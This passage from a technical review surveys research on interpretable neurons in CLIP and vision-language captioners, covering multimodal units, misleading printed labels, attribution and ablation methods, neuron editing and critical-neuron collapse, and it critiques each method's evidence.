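For a few units, Goh and colleagues labelled pictures from the whole range of activation, not just the top images. They labelled about 650 pictures for a unit that responds to Donald Trump. Of the pictures that activated it above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to him. The unit also responds, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence. For a unit that responds to part of Africa, the kind of picture varies more with the level of activation. Its strongest activations, the only ones a gallery of top images would show, are for flags and country names. Its medium activations, which are much more common, mostly reflect people's ethnicity.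 Goh and colleagues point out that this method measures how often the pictures that activate a unit are related to its concept, but not how many pictures of the concept fail to activate it.

CLIP has no dedicated unit for most of the people it can recognise. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found neither a San Francisco unit nor a neat combination of units for the city. Combinations of units do represent many emotions. For example, the units that best match the phrase "I feel jealous" are one for success and one for grumpiness. Goh and colleagues tested such combinations by artificially raising the activation of the leading unit while CLIP processed a blank image. This improved the match with the emotion word, which shows that these units affect how CLIP matches images with text.

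### Objects with misleading labels

Some units in CLIP respond both to a thing and to its written name, so a label attached to an object can mislead the model about what the object is. Goh and colleagues measured this by printing a word in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed 7% to 8% of the pixels. They recorded how often an ImageNet classifier built on RN50x4 switched to the intended wrong class. The classifier classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly without the added text.

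| Added text | Intended wrong class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The researchers found three of these texts by looking for units that respond to particular words. The unit for piggy banks, for instance, also responds to dollar signs and to "price" and "cheap". The unit's behaviour helped the researchers predict a mistake by the whole model. This doesn't show that the unit causes the mistake, since printed text changes the activity of many units at once.

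In transformer versions of CLIP, information about words written in a picture passes mostly through the attention layers. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which copy information between positions in parallel. Besides the image patches, the transformer processes a class token, an extra vector whose final value becomes CLIP's vector for the whole picture. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) ranked the heads by how much of the class token's attention goes to patches that contain text. Using this ranking, they switched off at most 10.1% of the heads. Accuracy on ImageNet pictures with misleading text rose by more than 20 points in every model, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one point. The feed-forward layers, which contain these models' neurons, tended to make the written word harder to read from the class token.

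Hufe and colleagues changed only what the attention heads add to the class token. Captioners such as LLaVA use the patch vectors instead, so the same change might not stop a label in the image from misleading them.

### Tracing a neuron's effect through later layers

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) labels a neuron by what it contributes to CLIP's image vector rather than by which pictures activate it. The experiments mainly use ViT-B-32, a 12-layer transformer version of CLIP.

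Let $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ be the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ on token $i$ of image $I$, and let $w^{l,n}$ be its output weights. The neuron adds $p_i^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n}$ to that token's residual stream. At the end, a matrix $P$ turns the class token (number 0) into the image vector, so the neuron's direct effect is

$$P\,p_0^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n}$$

Earlier work found that the direct effects of the feed-forward layers are nearly the same for every picture, so they can't explain how CLIP tells pictures apart. Ablating a neuron measures its total effect, but redundancy hides much of that effect, and later layers can compensate for its removal.

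Gandelsman and colleagues therefore follow one kind of route, from the neuron through the later attention heads to the output. An attention layer adds to the class token a weighted sum over all tokens $z_i$:

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{i} a_i^{l,h}(I)\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i$$

where $a_i^{l,h}(I)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives to token $i$, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the fixed matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. Putting the neuron's contribution in place of $z_i$ and adding up all later layers gives its second-order effect:

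$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \bigl(p_i^{l,n}(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\bigr)\bigl(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\bigr)$$

Only the first bracket depends on the picture. If the neuron has activation 2 on a patch and a head gives that patch 0.3 of its attention, this route adds 0.6 times a fixed vector to the image vector. (The full calculation also accounts for normalisation steps.)

To see where these effects matter, the researchers replaced the effects of all the neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 pictures. They then measured how accurately CLIP classified ImageNet photographs, which it does by comparing each image vector with the text vectors of the class names. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10. For layer 9, it fell to 29.6%, whereas replacing the neurons' activations and letting the later layers respond left it at 52.3%. The first number is lower because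 the calculation gives later layers no chance to compensate. It therefore indicates how much information normally takes this route, not how badly CLIP would do without the neurons.

Each neuron has a significant second-order effect on less than 2% of images, and replacing that effect with its average on the other images hardly changes accuracy.

### From a direction to a list of phrases

A neuron's effect could point in a different direction for every picture, because different heads may pass it on. Gandelsman and colleagues found that one direction per neuron is nearly enough:

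$$\phi_n^l(I) \approx x_n^l(I)\,r_n^l + b_n^l$$

The direction $r_n^l$ is the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects, the direction along which they vary most. The number $x_n^l(I)$ sets the direction's strength for each picture, and $b_n^l$ is the neuron's average effect. Replacing all the effects in a layer with this approximation made almost no difference to classification, although in layer 9 the direction accounts for only 48.2% of the variance. The remaining variance evidently has little effect on choosing among ImageNet's classes, but it might matter for a caption that mentions colours or positions.

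Since $r_n^l$ lies in the space that CLIP's images and texts share, text vectors can approximate it:

$$r_n^l \approx \sum_j \gamma_j^{l,n}\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

where $M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$ is CLIP's vector for phrase $t_j$ and only $m$ of the coefficients $\gamma_j^{l,n}$ are not zero. An algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit picks the phrase that best fits the direction, then the one that best fits what remains, and so on, readjusting the coefficients each time. The phrases came from the 30,000 most common English words or from about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT had written.

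For neuron 4 in layer 9, the top four words are "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". For neuron 2914, they are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the pictures on which this neuron has the largest effects show both cars and boats. Coefficients can also be negative, which means the neuron pushes the image vector away from the phrase.

Four words are only the first entries in a long list. Accuracy approached its original level when the researchers used 128 phrases per neuron. With so many phrases, the algorithm could probably approximate many directions that have no clear meaning, so good reconstruction alone is weak evidence that the phrases describe the neuron.

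In convolutional CLIP models, a single direction doesn't fully capture a neuron's effect on the output. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied the last convolutional layer and the attention layer that follows it. Approximating each neuron's effect with one direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and using four directions per neuron gave 70.0%. Using one direction for each pair of a neuron and an attention head kept accuracy at 70.7%. A butterfly neuron's effect through one of the heads, for example, is largest on pictures of clothing with butterflies. The pairs are still polysemantic, though less often than whole neurons.

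### Predicting errors, outlines and image content

A better test of the phrases is to use them to predict something new about CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues chose pairs of classes, such as dog and deer, and found the 100 neurons that most influenced CLIP's choice between them. From these neurons' phrases, they collected words that favour "deer" without meaning deer. A language model used the words to write descriptions of dog pictures, and an image generator produced the pictures. After the researchers removed pictures that showed the wrong animal, CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 as deer, compared with 0.3 when the phrases came from 100 random neurons. The other four pairs gave between 5.3 and 8.0 errors, compared with at most 1.3 for random neurons. Most of the pictures therefore did not cause errors, but the phrases do contain information about CLIP's mistakes.

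The researchers also used neurons to outline objects. They selected the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best matched the object's name, averaged their activation maps and applied a threshold. On ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of photographs with outlined objects, this method reached a mean IoU of 59.0%, compared with 58.1% for an earlier method based on direct effects and 49.8% for the model's raw attention. This is a good result for a method not trained on outlines, but because it comes from averaging 200 neurons, it doesn't measure how well any one of them marks an object.

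The same phrases can list what a picture contains. For each picture, Gandelsman and colleagues take the set $\mathcal{N}$ of neurons whose effect exceeds the 98th percentile and score each phrase by

$$w_j^I = \sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}} \gamma_j^{l,n}\,\lVert \phi_n^l(I) \rVert_2$$

In their examples, between 29 and 59 neurons in layer 9 passed this cut-off, and the ten highest-scoring words matched the objects and places shown. The top word usually came from one or two neurons. They give only examples and don't measure how often the words are right.

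### Neurons in a model trained on one child's experience

An encoder may also have units for things that its training text never mentioned. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) looked for such units in CVCL, a small relative of CLIP, in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*. CVCL was trained on about 200 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on their head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The training data paired 600,285 frames with 37,500 utterances directed to the child.

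Ke and colleagues labelled the neurons with CLIP-Dissect. The word list had 30,427 entries, including the words the child had heard, common English words and the names of 200 kinds of object in a test set. Each picture in the test set shows one object on a white background. For every object name that appeared among the labels, they kept the neuron $k^*$ that matched it best and used it as a classifier. Given four pictures, one of which shows the object, the method picks the picture that activates the neuron most:

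$$x^* = \arg\max_{x_i} q_{k^*}(x_i)$$

where $q_{k^*}(x_i)$ is the neuron's average activation on picture $x_i$. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model and method | Words in the child's vocabulary | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL, matching pictures with its text encoder | 36.2% | Not possible |
| CVCL, one neuron per word | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Same video without speech (DINO), one neuron per word | 77.5% | 78.0% |
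| CLIP, one neuron per word | 91.6% | 88.7% |

CVCL has neurons for some words missing from the child's recorded vocabulary, including "rug", "calculator" and "telescope". The model trained without any speech did about as well as CVCL, so most of this ability seems to come from the video. An image encoder can therefore distinguish things that its own text encoder has no word for, and in a captioner, a separate language model might supply the word.

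The accuracies apply only to words for which the method found a neuron, slightly less than half of the 200. It also found neurons for about 28% of them in a version of CVCL with random weights, so a label alone is weak evidence. The researchers also used the test pictures to choose the neurons, which probably raises the scores. Because the other three objects are chosen at random, a neuron that prefers flat shapes or woven textures could be mistaken for a rug neuron.

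Ke and colleagues cite the age at which people learn the words as further evidence that the model develops visual concepts before it has the words for them. Adults estimated that they had learned the words in CVCL's vocabulary at 5.0 years on average and those missing from it at 6.8 years. But parents use easy words with small children, so we would expect the missing words to be harder whether or not the neurons detect the objects.

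### From detection in the encoder to words in the caption

A concept can be present in the encoder's output and still have no effect on the answer. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found that vision-language models often did no better than chance on six vision-centred tasks, although their encoders represented the right answer. The information remained in every layer tested, and the paper concluded that the language model was failing to interpret it. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) likewise found that the relevant visual evidence could be read from the middle layers of three language models but had little effect on the output until the final layers.

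Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question was about. On 83 examples where this barely changed one model's prediction, simple classifiers trained on the encoders' outputs distinguished blurred from original pictures with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the six models tested changed their answers in only 2% to 11% of cases. This is limited evidence that the encoders represent concepts the models don't use, because the classifiers detected blur rather than the object in question, and a blurred dog may still be recognisable as a dog. In the fifth of one benchmark's data where blurring had the least effect, one model answered only 10.5% of the questions incorrectly.

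A unit's activation map does not show which parts of the picture the answer depends on. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) traced causes through vision encoders and found that the image tokens with the most influence on the answer often lie outside the object.

Ablating enough encoder neurons changes a model's descriptions. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, masked the encoder neurons of two models in order of importance until the descriptions fitted the pictures no better than random text would, though they were still fluent. This took 17% to 30% of the encoder's neurons in LLaVA-1.5 and 8% to 26% in InstructBLIP, depending on the kind of object. Since so many neurons had to be masked, removing a single horse neuron would probably change little. However, Lu and colleagues ranked neurons by overall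 importance, so their experiment doesn't show whether removing all the horse neurons would affect only the descriptions of horses.

SAE features allow more selective changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that lowering the features for knives and laptops in CLIP's output made LLaVA leave both out of its descriptions. The captioner therefore uses that information, but the features may combine many of the encoder's neurons. To test the neurons themselves, researchers would have to ablate those labelled "horse" and check whether "horse" disappears from captions while the other words stay, then repeat this with equally active neurons that have other labels. Schwettmann and colleagues tested the causal effect of neurons on captions, but in the language model rather than the encoder.

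## Neurons that turn image content into caption words

The GPT-J captioner uses a linear map to connect BEIT, which was trained only on images, to GPT-J, which was trained only on text. When a photograph shows a horse, the caption mentions a horse, so some step after BEIT's output must turn visual information into words.

Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that image content is translated into words inside GPT-J, in feed-forward neurons that they call multimodal. A multimodal neuron in GPT-J is active on part of a picture and makes a related word more likely in the caption. The term has a different meaning for CLIP, whose multimodal units respond both to a thing and to its printed name. Schwettmann and colleagues had also considered whether the linear map did the translation. It might have sent a horse patch to a vector close to GPT-J's vector for "horse", so that GPT-J only had to repeat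 the word, or it might have produced vectors that match no words and left the translation to GPT-J.

### Estimating what a neuron contributes to a word

To find the neurons behind the word "horse", Schwettmann and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much ablating each neuron would lower the word's probability. Ablating the neurons one at a time would measure this directly, but GPT-J has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so it would take far too long for thousands of photographs.

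Let $y_c$ be the logit of word $c$, the raw score that GPT-J converts into a probability. Let $Z_k$ be the value of neuron $k$ at one image patch, just before the layer's nonlinear function. The attribution score is

$$g_{k,c} = Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

The gradient measures how fast the logit changes as $Z_k$ changes. If we treat the logit as a straight line around its current value, then setting $Z_k$ to zero gives

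$$y_c(0) \approx y_c(Z_k) - Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k} = y_c(Z_k) - g_{k,c}$$

GPT-J's nonlinear function maps zero to zero, so the neuron outputs zero when $Z_k = 0$. The score is a first-order estimate of how much the logit would fall if we ablated the neuron at that patch. One backward pass gives the scores of all the neurons. The researchers compute them for the first noun in the caption, because the words before it are unlikely to have influenced it much.

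A straight line can be a poor approximation of how the logit depends on $Z_k$. Suppose the logit rises by 2 for each unit of $Z_k$ until $Z_k$ reaches 2, and then levels off. At $Z_k = 3$ the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although ablation would lower the logit by 4. Schwettmann and colleagues call the score a rough heuristic and check it with ablations.

The scores of individual neurons are small. The *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* lists the 20 highest scores for each of seven photographs, and the highest is 0.0214. By the straight-line estimate, silencing that neuron at that patch would lower the odds of the word by only about 2%, if the other words' logits stayed the same. A neuron can contribute at several patches, but the combined scores are still small. Unit 4923 in layer 5, for example, appears three times on one list,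 and its scores add up to 0.025.

### Decoding the output weights

A high score doesn't reveal what the neuron adds to the residual stream. That depends on its output weights $v_k$. At the end of the network, GPT-J multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $W_d$ to get a logit for every token. Schwettmann and colleagues apply the same matrix to the output weights alone:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_d\, v_k)$$

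The tokens with the highest probabilities are the neuron's decoded words. For the horse unit, they include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

This shortcut skips much of the computation. The horse unit acts in layer 14, at the position of an image patch. Attention layers must carry its contribution to the position where GPT-J predicts the next word, and later layers can change it. The decoding assumes that a direction represents the same word in layer 14 as in the last layer.

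Only half of the 100 highest-scoring neurons per picture are interpretable by the researchers' definition, which requires at least seven of a neuron's top ten tokens to be English dictionary words of three or more letters. The words don't have to be related. The remaining neurons may still matter for the caption. Unit 15864 in layer 9 decodes to "Advertisements" and to fragments such as "lihood", yet it is among the top 20 for five of the seven photographs, so it may do something that captions need in general.

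The decodable neurons often match the picture only loosely. The list for one photograph includes neurons for birds, aircraft, boats, insects, whales and islands. The caption's noun presumably comes from many such partial matches rather than from one neuron for the object.

### Comparing decoded words and active regions with the picture

Schwettmann and colleagues scored how well the words decoded from interpretable neurons matched 1,000 COCO photographs. They used CLIPScore to compare the words with each photograph and BERTScore to compare them with human-written captions. As a baseline, they paired each photograph with neurons from other photographs.

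| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded neurons, random pairings | 21.74 | 0.363 |
| Decoded neurons, correct pairings | 23.43 | 0.385 |
| GPT-J's captions | 23.62 | 0.525 |

The neurons' CLIPScore is close to that of the captions, but the comparison favors the neurons because each picture's figure appears to be the highest score among its neurons, whereas only one caption is scored. The random pairings have the same advantage, so the neurons' gain of 1.69 points over them is the fairer measure. This gain shows that the decoded words depend on the picture, but not how precisely.

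To check where the neurons are active, the researchers also enlarged each neuron's grid of patch activations, kept the top 5% and computed the overlap (IoU) with COCO's object outlines. In all 12 object categories they tested, high-scoring neurons matched the object better than random neurons from the same layers did. Over eight example photographs, the average map of the top neurons scored between 0.13 and 0.68. In a photograph where that map reached 0.68, the horse unit alone reached 0.36.

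A neuron could pass these tests by being active on the main object of any picture. To rule this out, Schwettmann and colleagues took ten varied ImageNet classes and, for each class, found the 20 interpretable neurons that most often scored highly. On new pictures, each group of neurons was most active on its own class. Because the classes were so varied, however, a neuron that responds to animals in general could appear specific to one animal.

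### Whether the projected image already contains words

To test the linear map, Schwettmann and colleagues took the vectors it produces for image patches and looked up the five nearest token vectors in GPT-J's vocabulary. In a photograph of a snowboarder, the nearest tokens for one patch were "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged". Over 1,000 photographs, the tokens had an average CLIPScore of 19.17, compared with 19.22 for tokens found in the same way from random vectors and 27.89 for nouns from human-written captions. They concluded that the projected image doesn't yet contain readable meaning.

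Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this conclusion in *LatentLens*. They argue that image vectors shouldn't be compared with a list of isolated tokens. They ran almost three million captions through each language model and stored the vectors it computed for words in context. They then found the stored vectors closest to each image vector, and GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words fitted the image patch. Averaged over 15 captioning models and all layers, 68% of image vectors had a fitting word, compared with 32% when they looked up the nearest tokens in the vocabulary and 24% when they applied the model's output matrix.

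The image vectors that enter the language model tend to be most similar to text vectors from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. A linear map may therefore produce something like the meaning of a word in a sentence, which a search among isolated tokens would miss. The results changed little when Krojer and colleagues used a purely linear map, and also held for DINOv2, an encoder trained without text.

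They didn't test GPT-J or BEIT, or whether these meanings affect the caption. Their judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the picture and words that were only conceptually related. But the near-identical scores of 19.17 and 19.22 no longer show that the projected vectors lack meaning. GPT-J's neurons may be turning meaning already in the vectors into particular words.

Objects can also become readable as words at different layers of the same model. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies a model's output matrix to image vectors at every layer. In its examples, patches on a hat and a bowl decode to the right word in the earliest layers, but patches on a plate do so only from the middle layers onwards.

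### Ablating up to 6,400 neurons

The ablations provide the strongest evidence that the high-scoring neurons affect captions. For each COCO validation picture, Schwettmann and colleagues ranked the neurons by attribution score and silenced increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest-scoring. Silencing the top 6,400 reduced the probability of the caption's original noun by 80% on average, while silencing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it.

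The captions changed too, as these examples from the supplement show:

| Top neurons ablated | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a dog with a cat | a man surfing on a wave | a man and his horse |
| 50 | a dog and a cat | a man in a kayak on a lake | a man and his horse |
| 100 | a lion and a zebra | a man in a kayak on a lake | the soldiers on the road |
| 800 | a tiger and a tiger | a man in a kayak | the soldiers |
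| 6,400 | a tiger | a girl in the water | the soldiers |

The captions stay fluent, and the replacements are often related to the original, as when a dog becomes a tiger. This fits the idea that the neurons carry information about what is in the picture and other parts of the network handle the grammar. With random neurons, all three captions stayed the same throughout.

The 6,400 neurons are about 1.4% of GPT-J's feed-forward neurons, which is a small share of the network but a very large number for one word. An 80% drop in probability is a fall by a factor of five, or 1.6 on the natural logarithmic scale. Spread evenly, this is 0.00025 per neuron, although the top-ranked neurons probably contribute much more than those at the bottom. The result supports a joint effect from a large group of neurons.

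The experiment also does not show that the group is specific to one concept. For the third picture, the first noun is "man", so the researchers ranked the neurons by their contribution to that word. Ablating the top 100 also removed the horse from the caption. The researchers made a new ranking for each picture, so they never tested one fixed set of horse neurons on many photographs of horses.

The random control could be stricter. Many randomly chosen neurons may be nearly inactive on a given picture, and silencing those would change little regardless of their function. A better comparison would use neurons that are as active as the high-scoring ones but have low attribution scores, or neurons that score highly for a different object in the same picture.

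Most of the high-scoring neurons are in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28 layers. Schwettmann and colleagues studied only this model, and they list other encoders and other types of input as open questions.

### Contributions at the position where the model writes

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, looked for such neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two models that had been trained to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Their contribution score needs no gradients. It uses the neuron's activation $o_i$ at the last position before the model writes token $t$:

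$$s_{i,t} = o_i\,(v_i \cdot u_t)$$

Here $v_i$ holds the neuron's output weights and $u_t$ is the row of the output matrix for token $t$. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if we ignore the normalisation before the output matrix, the final logit for $t$ is the sum of every neuron's score, plus terms for the attention layers and the input embedding.

The gradient score measures a neuron's effect from an image patch through all the later layers, while the contribution score measures only what the neuron adds directly at the position where the word appears. As expected from this difference, Pan and colleagues found their neurons mostly in the higher layers, whereas the GPT-J neurons were mostly in layers 5 to 10. For a photograph of a church, the top neuron in LLaVA decodes to "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". This neuron might be just as active when the model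 writes about churches without any picture.

Pan and colleagues tested their neurons on captions for 1,000 photographs from Flickr. They compared each noun in the caption with the ten tokens that its top neurons decode to. In LLaVA, the average BERTScore was 0.794 for neurons chosen by their contribution score, 0.652 for neurons chosen by the gradient score and 0.236 for the most active neurons. In InstructBLIP, the scores were 0.726, 0.339 and 0.626. The test itself favours the contribution score, because a neuron can only get a high contribution score for "church" if its output weights point towards "church", and its decoded tokens will then usually include the word.

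Their test of specificity has the same problem. They compared a neuron's scores for related and random concepts, and in LLaVA the averages over ten concepts were 2.333 and 0.014. But they defined the related concepts as the words the neuron decodes to most strongly, so the large difference follows almost directly from that definition and doesn't show that the neuron stays inactive on pictures of other things.

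In a more informative test, Pan and colleagues took five photographs whose captions shared a noun and counted how many of the top 100 neurons all five had in common. The share was above 20% in LLaVA and mostly above 40% in InstructBLIP. With the gradient score, it was mainly below 10% and 30%, respectively. So some neurons contribute to the same noun across different photographs, though most of the top 100 change from picture to picture. When the researchers shuffled the image patches before passing them to the language model, the top neurons stayed largely the same.

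To test causation, they added random noise to the output weights of a noun's top five neurons. LLaVA had described one photograph as a tree with many branches and leaves against a blue sky. Adding noise to the neurons for "sky" removed the sky from the description, but adding it to the neurons for "branches" turned the output into gibberish. Adding noise to five random neurons changed nothing. This control is weak too, because noise in the output weights has an effect only when the neuron is active, and random neurons may not be. Five strongly active neurons unrelated to the noun might have disrupted the caption just as badly.

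### Editing a neuron to replace a word

Pan and colleagues then replaced the random noise with a calculated change. To turn "cat" into "monkey", they take each top neuron for "cat" and add $\Delta w$ to its output weights $w$, choosing $\Delta w$ by gradient descent on

$$o_i\,\bigl[(w + \Delta w)\cdot u_{\text{cat}} - (w + \Delta w)\cdot u_{\text{monkey}}\bigr] + \beta\,\lVert \Delta w \rVert_2$$

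The part in brackets becomes smaller as the neuron adds less to the logit for "cat" and more to the logit for "monkey". The last term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the change small. The method needs no retraining because the activation $o_i$ is already known from the step that identified the neuron.

The gradient of the bracketed part of the formula always points along $u_{\text{cat}} - u_{\text{monkey}}$, so gradient descent moves the output weights in the opposite direction. After the edit, the neuron adds some "monkey" and subtracts some "cat" whenever it is active.

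Before the edit, both models described a photograph as a white cat sleeping in a tree. Afterwards, both wrote "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". Other target words gave less natural results. With "food", InstructBLIP wrote "a white food sleeping in a tree", and with "computer", LLaVA described a computer mouse resting on a branch.

In another example, the researchers edited LLaVA on one photograph of a bird so that it wrote "horse" instead. The edited model also described the bird in a second photograph as a horse, but its description of a river without birds did not change.

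These edits show that the neurons are active when the model is about to name the source object, since otherwise the added weights would do nothing, but not that the neurons originally caused the word. A neuron that was active for birds but had no effect on the caption could also make the model write "horse" once it was given new output weights. The river example suggests some selectivity, but a proper test would need many pictures of other animals. The method also replaces only single tokens, and many words consist of several tokens.

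### Visual, text and multimodal neurons

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) started from the neurons rather than from a word in the caption. They recorded the activations of all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in LLaVA-1.5's language model on 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions. For each neuron, they kept the 50 samples that activated it most and rescaled the activations so that its maximum was 10.

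A sample counts as visually activated if the neuron's activation exceeds 2 on more than four image tokens, and as text-activated if it exceeds 3 on more than two text tokens. Each sample is therefore one of four types: visual, text, multimodal (both) or unknown (neither). The probability that the neuron belongs to a given type is the share of the 50 samples of that type. For example, if 45 samples are visual and five are multimodal, the neuron is 90% visual.

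| Neurons more than 80% of one type | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No type above 80% | 69.2% | 69.5% |

More than two thirds of the neurons in both models have no clear type, so the categories describe the ends of a continuous range. The thresholds are also arbitrary, and changing them would change the share of neurons in each category. In both models, visual and text neurons are most common in the early and middle layers, and multimodal neurons in the late layers. One multimodal neuron activates on image patches that show doughnuts and on words about doughnuts in the description.

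Some "unknown" neurons still contribute to LLaVA's accuracy, although Xu and colleagues suggest that these neurons may be redundant. Removing the neurons with at least a 60% probability of being unknown, about 14.6% of all neurons, lowered accuracy on questions about pictures from 65.6% to 58.9%, while removing as many random neurons lowered it to 54.3%. Because each neuron's scale depends on its own maximum, some unknown neurons may be highly active on just one or two tokens per sample, which is too few to count.

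The researchers had GPT-4o describe each neuron from five of the neuron's top 20 samples. They darkened the image patches where the neuron was inactive so that the active regions stood out. GPT-4o described one neuron as responding to indoor settings when given the plain photographs, but to lamps when given the darkened ones.

They scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. For image tokens, a segmentation model called Grounded SAM 2 outlines whatever the description names, and the prediction is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. For text tokens, GPT-4o predicts a value from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations on five other samples from the top 20. A multimodal neuron gets the average of its image and text scores.

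| Average score in LLaVA-1.5 | Description from top samples | Description from random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Visual neurons | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text neurons | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Multimodal neurons | 0.235 | 0.175 |

These scores are low, even though the test used 800 clear examples of each neuron type and only samples that activate them strongly. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in a visual neuron's activity. For visual neurons, descriptions based on the top samples were barely better than those based on random samples. Some of the error comes from the simulation, since an outline filled with ones can't reproduce different levels of activity and the segmentation model may miss the object. Polysemantic neurons, such as a multimodal neuron that responds to both doughnuts and carrots, also make the task harder.

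Xu and colleagues removed the unknown neurons but didn't otherwise test how neurons affect the output. A neuron that is active for images of doughnuts and for the word "doughnut" might help produce the word or only respond to it.

### Causal tests in newer models

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, tested which neurons matter for captioning in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. They first measured each neuron's direct contribution much as Pan and colleagues did, but for the whole caption, with more weight on rarer words. They then replaced the output of an important attention head with the average of the other heads and recorded how much the neuron's contribution dropped. Neurons with large drops ranked highest, because they depend on information from these important heads.

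The researchers chose the neurons using one set of COCO photographs and masked the top 1% on another set. They measured the drop in BLEU-4, a score that counts the word sequences a caption shares with human-written captions.

| How the masked neurons were chosen | Drop in LLaVA-1.5 | Drop in Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| By activity (three methods) | 8.7–12.2% | 6.2–14.5% |
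| By contribution, without attention heads | 6.2% | 10.5% |
| By dependence on random heads | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| By dependence on important heads | 19.8% | 24.8% |

This confirms in two further models that a small, well-chosen set of neurons affects captions far more than a random set. It also improves on the GPT-J experiment because it tests the same neurons on images that were not used to choose them. Neither high activity nor direct contribution alone predicts causal importance well here. Using random heads already improves the ranking considerably, so only part of the gain comes from finding the right heads.

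Wang and colleagues also learned a scaling factor for each neuron in the most influential group, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. LLaVA's BLEU-4 rose from 0.129 to 0.141 and Qwen's from 0.224 to 0.234, whereas scaling random neurons slightly lowered both scores.

However, these neurons were identified by their effect on captioning in general. Many of them also matter for answering questions or reading text, and the experiment doesn't test whether some affect only the word "horse". The choice of photographs also influenced which neurons ranked highest. All the photographs came with text annotations, and the most influential group for captioning was shared with reading text. When the researchers removed the text from the pictures, the most influential group was one shared with answering questions.

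The search for such neurons has also spread to sound, with *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026).

### Neurons whose loss breaks all output

Removing a few neurons can destroy a captioner's output without removing any particular concept. In December 2025, Lu and colleagues reported that masking four units in LLaVA-1.5's language model made it produce empty or meaningless output for every picture, and even for prompts without a picture. The same four units had this effect for all ten kinds of object tested, from dogs to cups.

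Each feed-forward layer in LLaVA-1.5 expands its input from 4,096 numbers to 11,008 and then compresses the result back to 4,096. These four units are among those 4,096 outputs, unlike the horse unit, which is an ordinary feed-forward neuron. Masking one of them therefore stops the whole layer from adding anything to one coordinate of the residual stream. Among the ordinary neurons, which are in the expanded part of the layer, the researchers had to mask five. In both cases the critical units were in layers 1 and 30 of 32, counting from zero.

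Lu and colleagues found that the collapse is sudden by tracking perplexity, which is 1 when a model assigns a text full probability and rises as the probability falls. Masking the first four of the five neurons one after another made the descriptions fit the pictures less and less well, but perplexity stayed about the same. Masking the fifth as well raised it from about 2 to more than 7,000. Masking the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect.

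InstructBLIP was much more robust. It collapsed only after the researchers masked 1,000 to 14,400 units, depending on the object and the part of the layer. The experiments covered only these two models, each with a language model of about 7 billion parameters.

The cause probably has little to do with images, since text-only models fail in the same way. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports small sets of critical neurons in 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In some models, removing three neurons was enough to cause this failure. One 70-billion-parameter model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 as the capital of France with one critical neuron removed, 0.46 with two removed, and 0.000005 with all three removed. Ablating one neuron at a time would have missed most of this effect. Most of the critical neurons were in the outer layers, mainly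 in the compressing part of the feed-forward layers, as in LLaVA.

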